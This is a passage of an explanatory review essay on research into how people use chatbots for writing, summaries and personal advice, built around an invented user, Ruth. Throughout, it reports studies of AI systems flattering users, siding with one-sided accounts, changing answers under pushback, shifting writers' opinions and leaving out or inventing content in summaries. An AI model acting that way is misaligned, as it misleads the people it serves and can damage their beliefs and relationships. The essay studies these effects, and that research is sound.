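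Even this group tended to disagree with the statements on existing questionnaires for AI dependence. Many of those questionnaires build on addiction research and ask, for instance, whether the person could bear to lose access. Someone who has handed over many small decisions might honestly answer yes and score as not dependent.

All of this is self-reported, in answer to questions about dependence. Participants who had already noticed a problem would naturally look back and see a steady slide into dependence. Some were recruited through a newsletter for Microsoft interns, who are not typical 20-year-olds.

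### Three years of posts on r/ChatGPT

The Reddit forum r/ChatGPT opened the day after ChatGPT's launch, and its members were describing how they used it long before anyone surveyed them. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from December 2022 to November 2025, a period in which ChatGPT went from a novelty to an everyday tool. In January 2023, 61% of posts asking for help were about how to use it or sought general guidance. By November 2025 that had fallen to 26%, while complaints that it wasn't working as expected had risen from 17% to 32%. Posts about programming, role-playing games and what ChatGPT might one day do also became rarer.

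By contrast, posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or emotional support, and posts about feeling attached to it, began to increase in May 2024, when GPT-4o came out. Among posts describing how ChatGPT had improved the writer's life, the share about mental health rose from 14% before GPT-4o to 41% after it, while the share about productivity stayed at 23%.

When GPT-5 replaced the older models in August 2025, at least 30% of the next week's complaints involved emotional support or attachment. Relationships and personal reflection made up only about 2% of messages in the ChatGPT totals, so this use evidently matters to people far more than its volume suggests. It is also the use they are most likely to write about losing.

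The dates match those in the donor study, which strengthens the case that something changed in mid-2024, but they don't show what changed. OpenAI introduced memory in April 2024, GPT-4o in May and an improved voice mode in July, and any of these could have made people more willing to confide in ChatGPT. Dai and colleagues also stress that posts reflect what people find worth posting, so everyday writing help could have grown a lot even as posts about it disappeared from the forum.

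The posts also cannot show one person's use spreading from task to task. The 2,253 posts about therapy came from 2,052 different people, so most of them wrote about it only once. Some may have first used ChatGPT for help with an essay and later talked to it about their divorce, while others may have used it for emotional support from the start.

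## Handing over writing and summarising

When Ruth first asked the chatbot for help with her apology to her sister, she could have given it a finished letter and asked it to correct the spelling or reword the whole thing. She could also have given it a few notes to write up, or asked for an apology without having written anything herself.

About two-thirds of the writing requests that Chatterji and colleagues classified started from text the user supplied. These requests could range from adding a missing comma to rewriting a whole letter, so the figure doesn't show how much of the wording, or the thinking behind it, people still do themselves.

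### From correcting to drafting

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) measured how much it matters what material the AI is given. They asked 1,501 British adults for their views on three political proposals each. For every proposal, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a new paragraph based on the rating, the bullet points or the participant's paragraph, and the participant could edit the result. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved.

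The table gives the average difference between readers' ratings of people's own paragraphs and of the AI versions. It covers 20 qualities, such as clarity, confidence and anger, each scored out of 100. The middle column gives a rough equivalent for Ruth.

| What the chatbot received | Ruth's equivalent | Average shift in ratings |
|---|---|---|
| A full paragraph to rewrite | "Reword my apology" | 4.8 points |
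| A full paragraph to improve | "Make my apology better" | 6.0 points |
| Bullet points | "Write an apology from these notes" | 10.2 points |
| Only a rating of agreement | "Write an apology to my sister" | 10.5 points |

Listing reasons instead of supplying only a number did surprisingly little to reduce the difference between how people came across in the AI's text and in their own. Supplying a full paragraph roughly halved that difference, presumably because a paragraph also conveys the writer's tone and certainty. The ratings measure readers' impressions, though, so the listed reasons may still have kept the argument closer to what the writer meant.

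An AI model can change a text's meaning even when asked only to correct it. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three AI models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, using an expert's comments. The essays dated from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. One student had argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for the cars. Asked to fix only the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and still concluded that America was not ready. This edit reversed the student's reason and dropped the "perhaps".

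When the researchers asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56% and used 40 to 87% more adjectives. The students' own revisions typically changed either by less than 5%. Losing pronouns matters in an apology, where "I shouted at you" can become "harsh words were exchanged". The researchers tested the companies' smaller, cheaper models, and larger ones may be better at preserving meaning.

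### When the draft comes first

Suppose Ruth told her sister at their mother's birthday, "You only visit when you need money." Ruth later asks a chatbot to write an apology for "what I said at Mum's birthday". The chatbot writes three graceful paragraphs in which Ruth regrets her hurtful words, explains that she has been under stress and hopes they can move on.

Writing the letter herself would have required Ruth to remember what she said and decide which part of it was unfair, but she can approve the draft just by reading it and finding nothing wrong.

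The draft also determines what the apology covers. It gives stress as an explanation, which had not occurred to Ruth. It leaves out the remark about money because she never mentioned it, and she is less likely to notice that omission than a clumsy sentence. The tone is calm and warm, though Ruth is ashamed and still a little angry.

She then changes "deeply regret" to "am really sorry", adds her sister's nickname and leaves the rest of the three paragraphs as it was. Most participants in Röttger and colleagues' study did less. They were told to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time, and usually only slightly.

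Those participants had already written their own paragraph on the same question, so they weren't just saving themselves work when they preferred the AI's version in 63% of cases. In about half of those cases, they said it expressed their opinion better than their own paragraph had. That may well be true, because people can recognise their own view in someone else's words. But they also objected to the idea of AI making their views seem more extreme, which the AI paragraphs they approved had done.

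People seem to overlook similar changes in personal letters. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people wrote pieces where personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows, eulogies and apologies. They wrote some alone and produced others by editing an AI draft based on their own notes. One participant cut "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man".

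The researchers compared the letters using software that recognises authors by their style. Editing brought the letters closer to each person's own style, but they remained closer to the AI's. The participants rated the edited letters as being as true to their style as those they had written alone. Perhaps the software counts habits that people don't care about. The participants also knew that nobody would receive the letters. If Ruth were writing a real apology, she might edit more carefully, or she might be upset and want to finish quickly.

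Once Ruth sends the message, she is responsible for what it says. If her sister replies that stress is no excuse, Ruth will have to defend or withdraw a point she never thought of making.

### Effects on the writer's opinions

A writing assistant can change what people believe as well as what they write. In an early experiment, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues had people write about whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023). Some received suggestions from a language model that the researchers had set to favour one side. Afterwards, 45% of those whose model favoured social media said it was good for society, while people who wrote without a biased model were evenly divided. Most participants did not notice the bias, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), and the effect appeared again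 with a second topic.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments with 2,582 people in all. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools, and some received suggested phrases in favour of testing. Their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote alone. This was true even of the 30% or so who accepted none of the suggestions. Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, which had a weaker effect, so new information can't fully account for the change.

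In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance, then had them write about the death penalty, fracking or one of two other topics. Opinions again moved towards the AI's side, while the control group's did not. Telling people about the bias, whether before or after they wrote, made no difference. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of the people who had AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

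The researchers built these assistants to favour one side of an issue and measured participants' opinions only shortly after they wrote. The experiments show that writing with a biased assistant can change someone's mind, at least briefly, but not how often ordinary chatbots do so.

Chatbots can also misstate a writer's opinion without being told to take a side. In Röttger and colleagues' study, AI help made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale. Abdulhai and colleagues found what looks like the opposite when they asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them a chatbot. The share of essays that took no side was 69% higher among people who had the chatbot write much of the text than among those without one.

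The results may differ because the chatbots were given different information. The models in Röttger and colleagues' study were given at least the strength of the writer's agreement or disagreement, and they overstated it. A chatbot given only an open question may set out both sides. The participants in the happiness study also chose how much to rely on the chatbot, so the heavy users may already have had weaker opinions. Those who used it only for information or criticism wrote essays much like the control group's.

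An apology could go wrong in the same way. If the chatbot is told only that two sisters quarrelled, it may write that both said things they regret. Nobody has tested whether sending such a letter would make Ruth believe it, but one of Williams-Ceci's explanations for the results is that people infer what they think from what they have written.

Röttger and colleagues also tried to stop the exaggeration. Warning writers that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme changed neither how often they edited nor which version they preferred. Generating several paragraphs and picking the one predicted to be closest to the writer's own position cut the exaggeration by 55%. But people then preferred the AI's paragraph in only 49% of cases, down from 59%, probably because these versions also sounded less clear and confident. People might therefore like a chatbot less if a company made it more faithful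 in this way.

### Sameness, and how much text is AI-written

AI help can improve each piece of writing while making many people's writing more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which ideas from AI improved individual stories but made them more similar to one another. Baumler and colleagues found that style also became more alike. A person's edited letters were more like other participants' edited letters than like that person's own unaided writing.

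This is partly because AI changes weak writing most. In Röttger and colleagues' study, participants whose own paragraphs had sounded least confident gained about 18 points for confidence, while those who already sounded confident gained less than 3.

AI rewriting can also remove traces of a writer's first language, as *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found with research paper abstracts. The researchers ran every abstract through the same model, so the effect in everyday use is probably smaller. Many authors who worry that reviewers will mark them down for their English would welcome losing these traces.

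How much this matters for public writing depends on how much of it involves AI, and each available estimate covers only one kind of text. Abdulhai and colleagues cite an analysis of 75,000 peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading AI conference. Detection software classed 21% of the reviews as AI-generated, although the conference forbade such reviews. In Abdulhai and colleagues' own comparison, AI-generated reviews had scores one point higher on average and focused less on whether a paper was clear or important.

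In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham (2026) put 712 real questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and found that about 16% of the web sources they cited were AI-generated. Neither figure gives the share of all public text that is AI-generated, because people who review AI papers probably use AI more than most, and search tools cite only a selection of pages. Detection software also makes mistakes and has no access to private messages like Ruth's.

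### Memory and ownership

The best-known study of memory for AI-assisted writing, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), is also one of the smallest. It assigned 54 people to write essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools, and recorded their brain activity with electrodes. Over three sessions, the ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote what they had written. According to the blog post *Your Brain on AI*, 83% of that group could not recall a single sentence, which would be 15 of its 18 people.

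In a published commentary, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that the design needed about 159 participants. They find that the paper is inconsistent about which group quoted better in the fourth session, which only 18 people completed. They consider quoting one sentence a poor test of learning because understanding the argument matters more. The search-engine group did as well at quoting as the group without tools, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that relying more on a tool harms memory more.

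Another small experiment, on programming, had similar results. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh (2026) gave 55 students three programming tasks to do with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the tasks, against 69% for the web search group. But they scored lower on a test of what they remembered, 41% against 53%, and credited less of the code to themselves.

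People can also forget which ideas were theirs. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, had 184 people think of solutions to problems such as plastic in the oceans and then write a sentence about each one. A chatbot supplied half of the ideas and helped with half of the sentences. A week later, the researchers showed people their sentences and asked where each idea had come from:

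| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Chance of naming the idea's source correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 92% |
| Own | Chatbot | 64% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79% |
| Chatbot | Own | 38% |

Guessing between the two possible answers would have been right half the time. People did worse than that when they had put a chatbot's idea into their own words, because they usually remembered the idea as their own. They also overestimated how well they had done. Someone who looks back over a year of letters to work out what the chatbot contributed is therefore likely to underestimate it.

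People can also remember who wrote a text and still feel that it isn't really theirs. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) had 176 people write an email alone, then a proposal and a cover letter with AI suggestions. Participants rated their sense of ownership 0.85 to 1 point lower on a seven-point scale for the two assisted texts. The tasks themselves may explain some of the difference, since the unaided text was always the email. Suggestions in the person's own style reduced this drop by about 0.4 points, although people who got them also used more of the AI's text.

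Whether the person or the AI writes first may matter more than how much the AI helps. In *PeerPen* (2026), people used AI to write supportive messages to others with mental health problems. Several who had edited AI text felt like proofreaders, and one thought it would have worked better to write a draft first and have the AI refine it.

*When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) cites a study in which people who worked out their own ideas before using ChatGPT did best on a later task without it, though that was a single task. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers who ran the experiments on biased assistants, told Science News that he asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts. Even a bad first draft might be enough for Ruth, since it would at least contain the remark about money.

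### How recipients judge the message

Readers who don't know that an author used AI tend to think better of that author. Röttger and colleagues gave each of 802 readers 20 pence and let them pass any of it to a paragraph's author. The money passed on would triple and the author would choose how much to return, so passing on more showed more trust. Readers passed on about 1.6 pence more when AI had written the paragraph. In another test with 7,996 readers, the AI paragraphs were slightly more persuasive.

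A message is less useful to its sender once readers know that AI helped write it. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) describes experiments with hypothetical messages, some apologising and some blaming, with or without a label saying that AI had helped. Readers took the labelled messages as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. An apology is partly meant to provide such evidence, so the label undermines part of its purpose.

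Together, these results give people a reason to use AI without saying so, and many probably do. *AnchoredAI* (2025) cites research in which people felt less ownership the more AI contributed, but still named themselves as the authors. They were also more willing to credit a human ghostwriter than an AI one.

Röttger and colleagues' readers, however, were strangers reading about politics. Ruth's sister has been reading her messages for years and may notice at once that this one doesn't sound like Ruth. If she asks, Ruth will have to explain why she used a chatbot as well as the remark about money.

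### What writers gain

For much everyday writing, these drawbacks matter little and the benefits are large. Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave 453 professionals short writing tasks from their own fields, such as press releases and delicate emails. Those with access to ChatGPT took 40% less time, and evaluators rated their work 18% higher. The study used an early version of ChatGPT, so today's models may help more.

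Writing with AI can also be less tiring. Zhang and colleagues' participants reported about 0.9 points less mental effort on the assisted tasks, and quality was much the same. The difference in effort was smaller for Baumler and colleagues' personal letters, but 58 of the 81 participants said that in future they would rather edit a draft than write alone. However, the heavy users in Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment reported struggling just as much as people without a chatbot. They were also just as satisfied with their essays, though they found them less creative and less like their own voice.

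The people who find writing hardest may gain most. In Röttger and colleagues' study, AI roughly quadrupled the odds that readers would take the writer for a native English speaker. That could help an immigrant applying for a job or complaining to a landlord, but the participants were a cross-section of British adults, so the study doesn't directly measure the benefit to second-language writers. The evidence for disabled writers is more often testimony. Autistic ChatGPT users, for example, described turning jumbled thoughts into clear text. Losing some personal style matters little to someone who would otherwise send no letter.

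### Summaries

A summary is harder to check than a draft. When Ruth reads the apology the chatbot drafted, she can compare it with what she meant to say, though she doesn't always. But suppose her sister replies with four pages and Ruth, dreading them, asks for a summary. It says that her sister is hurt and wants to make up, but leaves out a paragraph about their father's funeral, which her sister has been angry about for years. Nothing in the summary shows that the paragraph exists, so Ruth can only find out by reading the letter.

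In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025), doctors compared AI-written notes with transcripts of the consultations. They found that 1.5% of the sentences in the notes contained something the model had made up. Omissions were more common, affecting 3.5% of the sentences in the transcripts, and the doctors classed about a sixth of them as serious. Someone who has read only the summary would not notice an omission, though a doctor who was at the consultation might.

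Summaries can also overgeneralise, for example by turning "the drug helped patients in this trial" into "the drug helps patients". *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 AI summaries with the scientific texts they summarised. ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of cases, even though some prompts asked for accuracy. AI summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to contain such broad claims. Newer models have since replaced all three, but among the models tested, the newer ones tended to do worse.

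Both kinds of error make a text seem simpler than it is, so they may make the summary read better. Checking it properly means reading the original, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. In practice, people have to decide beforehand which texts they can safely leave unread. Newsletters usually qualify, but Ruth could probably have guessed that she needed to read her sister's letter herself.

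## Asking a chatbot what to do

Suppose Ruth does read her sister's four pages and finds the paragraph about their father's funeral. Her sister arranged it alone and has resented that ever since. Ruth asks a chatbot how families usually share such work, which is a request for information. She then asks why her sister is raising this now, whether she was wrong to leave it all to her sister, and whether she should reply tonight. Here she is asking for verdicts, meaning conclusions about her own life that she could adopt as they stand.

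### From information to verdicts

Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, liken such requests to consulting an oracle. They sorted personal questions by whether the user wanted a conclusion or help in reaching one, across four kinds of task. Ruth could put each of her questions either way:

| Task | Asking for a verdict | Asking for help in reaching one |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding someone | Why is my sister bringing this up now? | What reasons might she have for bringing it up now? |
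| Judging right and wrong | Was I wrong to leave the funeral to her? | How might different people see this? |
| Choosing what to do | Should I reply tonight? | What are my options, and where might each lead? |
| Expressing oneself | Write my reply | Make my reply shorter |

In two public collections of chatbot conversations, people asked for a verdict in more than 90% of their personal questions about understanding people or judging conduct. When the question was about what to do, they asked the chatbot to choose about 45% of the time. Part of the difference may come from how people normally phrase questions, since someone who wonders why her sister is angry will ask why. The labels also record only what people typed, and someone could ask "Was I wrong?" and treat the answer as one opinion among several.

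The researchers also analysed 140,834 messages from the chat histories of 52 Americans, sent between December 2022 and August 2026. For a given person, the odds that a personal question asked for a verdict rose about 40% a year. Requests for verdicts more than doubled each year, but total messages doubled too, so these requests didn't clearly become a larger share of total use. The sample is small, and the researchers chose people who already used chatbots for personal questions.

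People seem to ask chatbots for verdicts more readily than they ask one another. In an experiment reported in *LLMs as Oracles*, 520 people discussed a decision of their own, such as whether to get back in touch with someone, with a partner introduced as either an AI or another participant. Both partners were AI models, one of them playing a person. Participants asked for a verdict in 20% of their messages to the partner labelled as an AI and 11% of those to the partner labelled as human. The two partners also behaved differently, so the label may not explain the whole gap, but the gap had already appeared in people's second message, after a single reply.

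A chatbot can also give a verdict that the user didn't ask for. Of seven models given the same questions, GPT-5.5 gave verdicts most often, whether or not the user had asked for one.

### One side of the story

Who was at fault over the funeral depends on facts that Ruth may leave out. She tells the chatbot that her sister likes to be in charge and never asked for help. Her sister might describe two weeks of phone calls that Ruth didn't return. If a chatbot heard only one side each time, it could reasonably tell each sister that the other was at fault, without flattering either of them.

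Such an account proves little, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 people have quarrelled with a relative, and half of them are mostly to blame. Of the 50 who are not to blame, 45 tell the chatbot a story in which the relative is at fault. So do 35 of the 50 who are, because people know their own reasons better than anyone else's. If the chatbot believed all 80 stories, it would be right about 45 of them, or 56%, little better than tossing a coin. Asking Ruth for more detail might not help much, because it would come from the same person.

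A friend also hears Ruth's side first, but may have been at the funeral, or may remember that Ruth told a similar story about her last flatmate. Chatbots also rarely ask for clarification where a person would, and tend to fill in the missing facts and commit to an answer, according to research cited in *LLMs as Oracles*.

### Guidance and flattery on Claude

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measures how often people ask Claude what to do. The company sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. A classifier then picked out conversations in which people asked what they themselves should do, excluding requests for facts or general opinions. About 38,000 conversations, or 6% of the filtered sample, met this definition.

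Four subjects made up 76% of these conversations: health and wellness (27%), careers (26%), relationships (12%) and personal finance (11%). Questions like Ruth's made up only about 0.7% of all conversations. Some of the other questions carried higher stakes, such as those about medication doses, infant care, immigration and credit card debt. Some of the people asking them told Claude they had come because they couldn't get or afford a professional, so their alternative to imperfect advice may have been no advice at all.

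In 22% of the conversations, people mentioned having sought support from others, such as family, friends or professionals. The true share is probably higher, since people have no particular reason to tell a chatbot whom else they have asked. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show what people did afterwards, or whom they would have asked without Claude.

Another classifier checked for sycophancy, based on whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. People ask about relationships far more often than about spirituality, so relationships accounted for the largest number of sycophantic conversations, about a third of the total as calculated from the published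 percentages.

In some of these conversations, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong, although it had heard only the user's account. In others, it helped people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they had asked it to look for signs of it.

Claude was also sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back against its answer, compared with 9% of those without pushback. When one person asked whether their texts were clingy, an older model changed its answer after the person objected. But changing an answer is sometimes right. If Ruth objects that she was in hospital the week of the funeral, a good adviser should reconsider. It can be hard to judge when to do so, because the same person may object with a new fact or with only a complaint.

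Anthropic partly attributes the high rate of flattery in relationship conversations to pushback from users, which occurred in 21% of those conversations, against an average of 15% elsewhere. Pushback can explain only a little of the difference, because even if users had pushed back in every relationship conversation, the expected rate of flattery would be 18%, below the observed 25%. Users' one-sided accounts probably matter more. All these figures come from a Claude model grading other Claude conversations, and staff checked only a small subset by hand. They describe the models in use in early 2026, and Anthropic has since trained newer ones to flatter less.

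### Whether people would advise any better

People flatter one another too, so these rates mean little without a human comparison. In the best-known comparison, Cheng, Lee and colleagues found chatbots more affirming than people. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, object that most of the human replies came from Reddit, where arguing is the norm. Friends might be much more agreeable than Reddit users.

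Participants discussed a decision in live text chats with either ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant. The chatbot affirmed what the person wanted to do in 87% of conversations, and the human advisers did so in 47%. Both rarely disagreed openly. The human advisers were strangers who wrote about 65 words each, compared with 525 from the chatbot, so some may have affirmed less simply because they said less. A close friend or relative would have more to say and more reason to be tactful.

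Flattering advice can still be good. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts compared chatbots' answers to questions about well-being with the most popular answers on Reddit. They ranked the chatbots' answers higher overall, and for effectiveness and warmth. Someone choosing between a chatbot and an internet forum may well get better advice from the chatbot.

### Flattery and making up

The main worry about flattering advice is its effect on the quarrel the person asked about. In an experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, flattery made people less willing to make amends. The experiment measured only intentions, so it doesn't show how many fewer apologies people actually made.

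In a study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*) found no support for the idea that flattery has this effect by making the other person look worse. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than people who had talked to a neutral one, and were just as able to take the other person's perspective.

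The two results are compatible. Ruth could think no worse of her sister and still conclude that she herself has nothing to apologise for. The experiments also used different chatbots and asked different questions, so it is still uncertain how flattery discourages people from repairing relationships.

A sycophantic chatbot may also discourage people from talking to anyone else. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 592 people named someone they would normally confide in and then discussed a personal situation with a chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to make this confidant understand, and were more likely to feel they had talked about the situation enough. Both effects were small, but they could mean that Ruth doesn't ring the cousin who was at the funeral and could correct her account.

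### Whether people follow the advice, and whether it helps

Company transcripts end when the user stops typing, so researchers have to contact people later to find out what they did next. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues did this in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. They had a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK each talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

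The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups. Eight discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. These groups differed in how cautious the chatbot was, how concrete its advice was, and whether it had personal details about the participant. The ninth group chatted about hobbies. About 95% of participants answered a second survey two to three weeks later.

By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, while 59.5% of the hobby group said they had followed the suggestions they received. Much of the 75.6% may therefore reflect how readily people try a suggestion, or say they have. Giving the chatbot personal details raised the rate only slightly, from 73.6% to 77.7%.

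People did not become clearly more cautious when more was at stake. Luettgau and colleagues used AI graders to estimate how consequential, time-consuming and hard to reverse each piece of advice was. More than 60% of people followed advice at the high end of that scale. Among people with the most severe problems, 62% followed the advice. They take this as a sign that people may not adjust their reliance to the risk.

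That conclusion depends on the quality of the advice, most of which seems to have been sound. A filter screened every reply and replaced those it judged harmful. Without it, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful message. Following sensible advice about a serious problem isn't a mistake, and the study can't show whether people would have followed bad advice just as readily.

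The advice did not make people feel better than a chat about hobbies did. Immediately afterwards, people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than the hobby group, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes thinking about the problem. At the second survey, well-being was about the same in both groups. People who followed the advice reported greater improvement than people who didn't, but so did people who followed suggestions about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to make a change are more likely both to act on a suggestion and to feel better.

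Well-being is a narrow measure of advice, though, because a tip about a job application may be useful without making anyone happier within three weeks. The trial also tested only a single conversation, used a model that newer ones have since replaced, and had no comparison group of people who discussed their problems with a friend.

Maier and colleagues compared AI advice with human advice using a decision about money, rather than people's memories of what they had done. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5 first, some with another person and some with nobody. Participants rated the chatbot as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet the average amount pledged was £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after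 none, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance. A larger study might still find that advice lowered donations a little.

The chatbot's suggestions may explain why it had so little influence. When the researchers asked the model on its own how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it suggested donating about £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisers. It apparently adjusted its suggestions to what people already wanted.

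A person can follow advice without being influenced by it. If Ruth is inclined not to reply, and the chatbot detects this and tells her to wait a week, she can truthfully report that she followed its advice, even though it may have changed only how confident she feels. But Luettgau's participants were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, which suggests that chatbots sometimes gave them new ideas.

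### When advice could leave someone worse off

Averages can hide a small number of conversations that go badly wrong. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for these among 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are false, value judgements are not authentically the person's own, or actions don't fit the person's values. A transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, which is the risk that a conversation pushes someone in one of these directions. It takes three forms:

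| Form | What it could look like for Ruth | Most common pattern in the conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot confirms that her sister raised the funeral to manipulate her | Claude validates what the user already believes, often about another person's thoughts or feelings |
| Value judgement distortion | She asks who was in the wrong and adopts the answer | Claude passes judgement on someone's character |
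| Action distortion | She sends a reply that the chatbot wrote and told her to send | Claude supplies a complete script, usually for a personal relationship |

In all three, users typically asked for what they got, such as a judgment on whether they were wrong or advice on what to say, and they seldom challenged the answer. Some returned for 50 or more exchanges to get ready-made romantic messages, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending. False beliefs tended to grow more elaborate as a conversation went on, whereas requests for moral verdicts and scripts mostly stayed at the same level.

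The researchers had a Claude model rate each form as absent, mild, moderate or severe. Reality distortion potential was the form most often rated severe, in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any form appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health and less than 1% of those about software.

The 8% does not measure how many people Claude harmed, because a user can reach the moderate level for action distortion just by regularly asking what to do about important matters, even if every answer is good. The ratings are also approximate. More than 95% of them were within one level of a human's rating, but a one-level difference can separate "mild", which the 8% excludes, from "moderate", which it includes.

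Sharma and colleagues argue that deferring to someone is not harmful in itself. Children defer to their parents, and patients to their doctors. A doctor controls a patient's access to medicines and shapes how the patient understands the illness, so that relationship also has disempowerment potential. It becomes disempowering only if the doctor acts against the patient's interests as the patient sees them. On this view, if Ruth asks a chatbot whether to reply and its answer fits the facts and what she cares about, the exchange has not disempowered her.

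They take the same view of losing a skill. Sailors who navigate by GPS may forget how to steer by the stars, but they can still get where they want to go. The loss matters only if the skill was part of how a person sees the world accurately, works out what matters or acts on it. Deciding what one thinks of a sister's letter seems closer to that kind of skill than steering by the stars does. The researchers let each person discover their own values, which respects people's differences but makes the standard hard for an outsider to apply.

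Some people sent partners, former partners and relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached, then returned to the conversation and said they regretted it. They wrote "It wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition." Signs that someone had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million.

Signs that someone had adopted a false belief were more common, at 0.048%, but most of those users still held the belief and so expressed no regret. Some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. The researchers found no clear case of someone adopting values that weren't their own, which is unsurprising because the person would have to notice this and say so in the same chat.

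The researchers point out that these figures are therefore probably too low. But relying on regret can also lead to overcounting. If Ruth sends a blunt message and her sister stops speaking to her, Ruth may say the message wasn't really her, even if she meant every word at the time.

Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at a rate of one in 1,300, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. About 300,000 would involve someone who seemed severely vulnerable, for example because of a mental health crisis. The calculation assumes that other chatbots behave like Claude and attract similar users, which the researchers doubt. It also counts conversations rather than people, so one person in a prolonged delusion could account for many of them.

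The harm can also compound. If Ruth breaks with her sister because of something untrue, she loses the person best placed to correct it.

The problem may be growing. Among conversations that users chose to rate, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, even among conversations on the same subject. The researchers could not tell whether Claude had changed, people had become more willing to confide in it, or different people had started leaving ratings. Users also tended to rate the affected conversations more highly than others, so they may not have seen a problem.

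### Asking again over several weeks

Repeated use might make people ask for more verdicts, and the chatbot's manner might affect how quickly this happens. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans that provides evidence on both points. Most participants discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, challenging or neutral chatbot, while a control group used no chatbot. *LLMs as Oracles* later analysed 95,405 messages from the 1,015 participants who had talked to a chatbot.

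| Chatbot's manner | Messages asking for a verdict | Trend over three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 5.4% | Rose significantly |
| Challenging | 5.5% | Rose, but not significantly |
| Neutral | 4.4% | Rose, but not significantly |

Requests for verdicts (last column) rose in all three groups, but the rise was statistically significant only in the flattery group. When the researchers compared the trends directly, they found no difference between them, so the trial doesn't show that flattery speeds up reliance.

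Overall, people asked both opinionated chatbots for slightly more verdicts than they asked the neutral one. That makes sense if an adviser who takes sides prompts people to ask which side is right. So making a chatbot more argumentative would not necessarily lead people to think for themselves. The growth in these requests seems to have come mainly from requests to interpret people and situations in the sycophantic group, and from requests to judge right and wrong in the challenging group.

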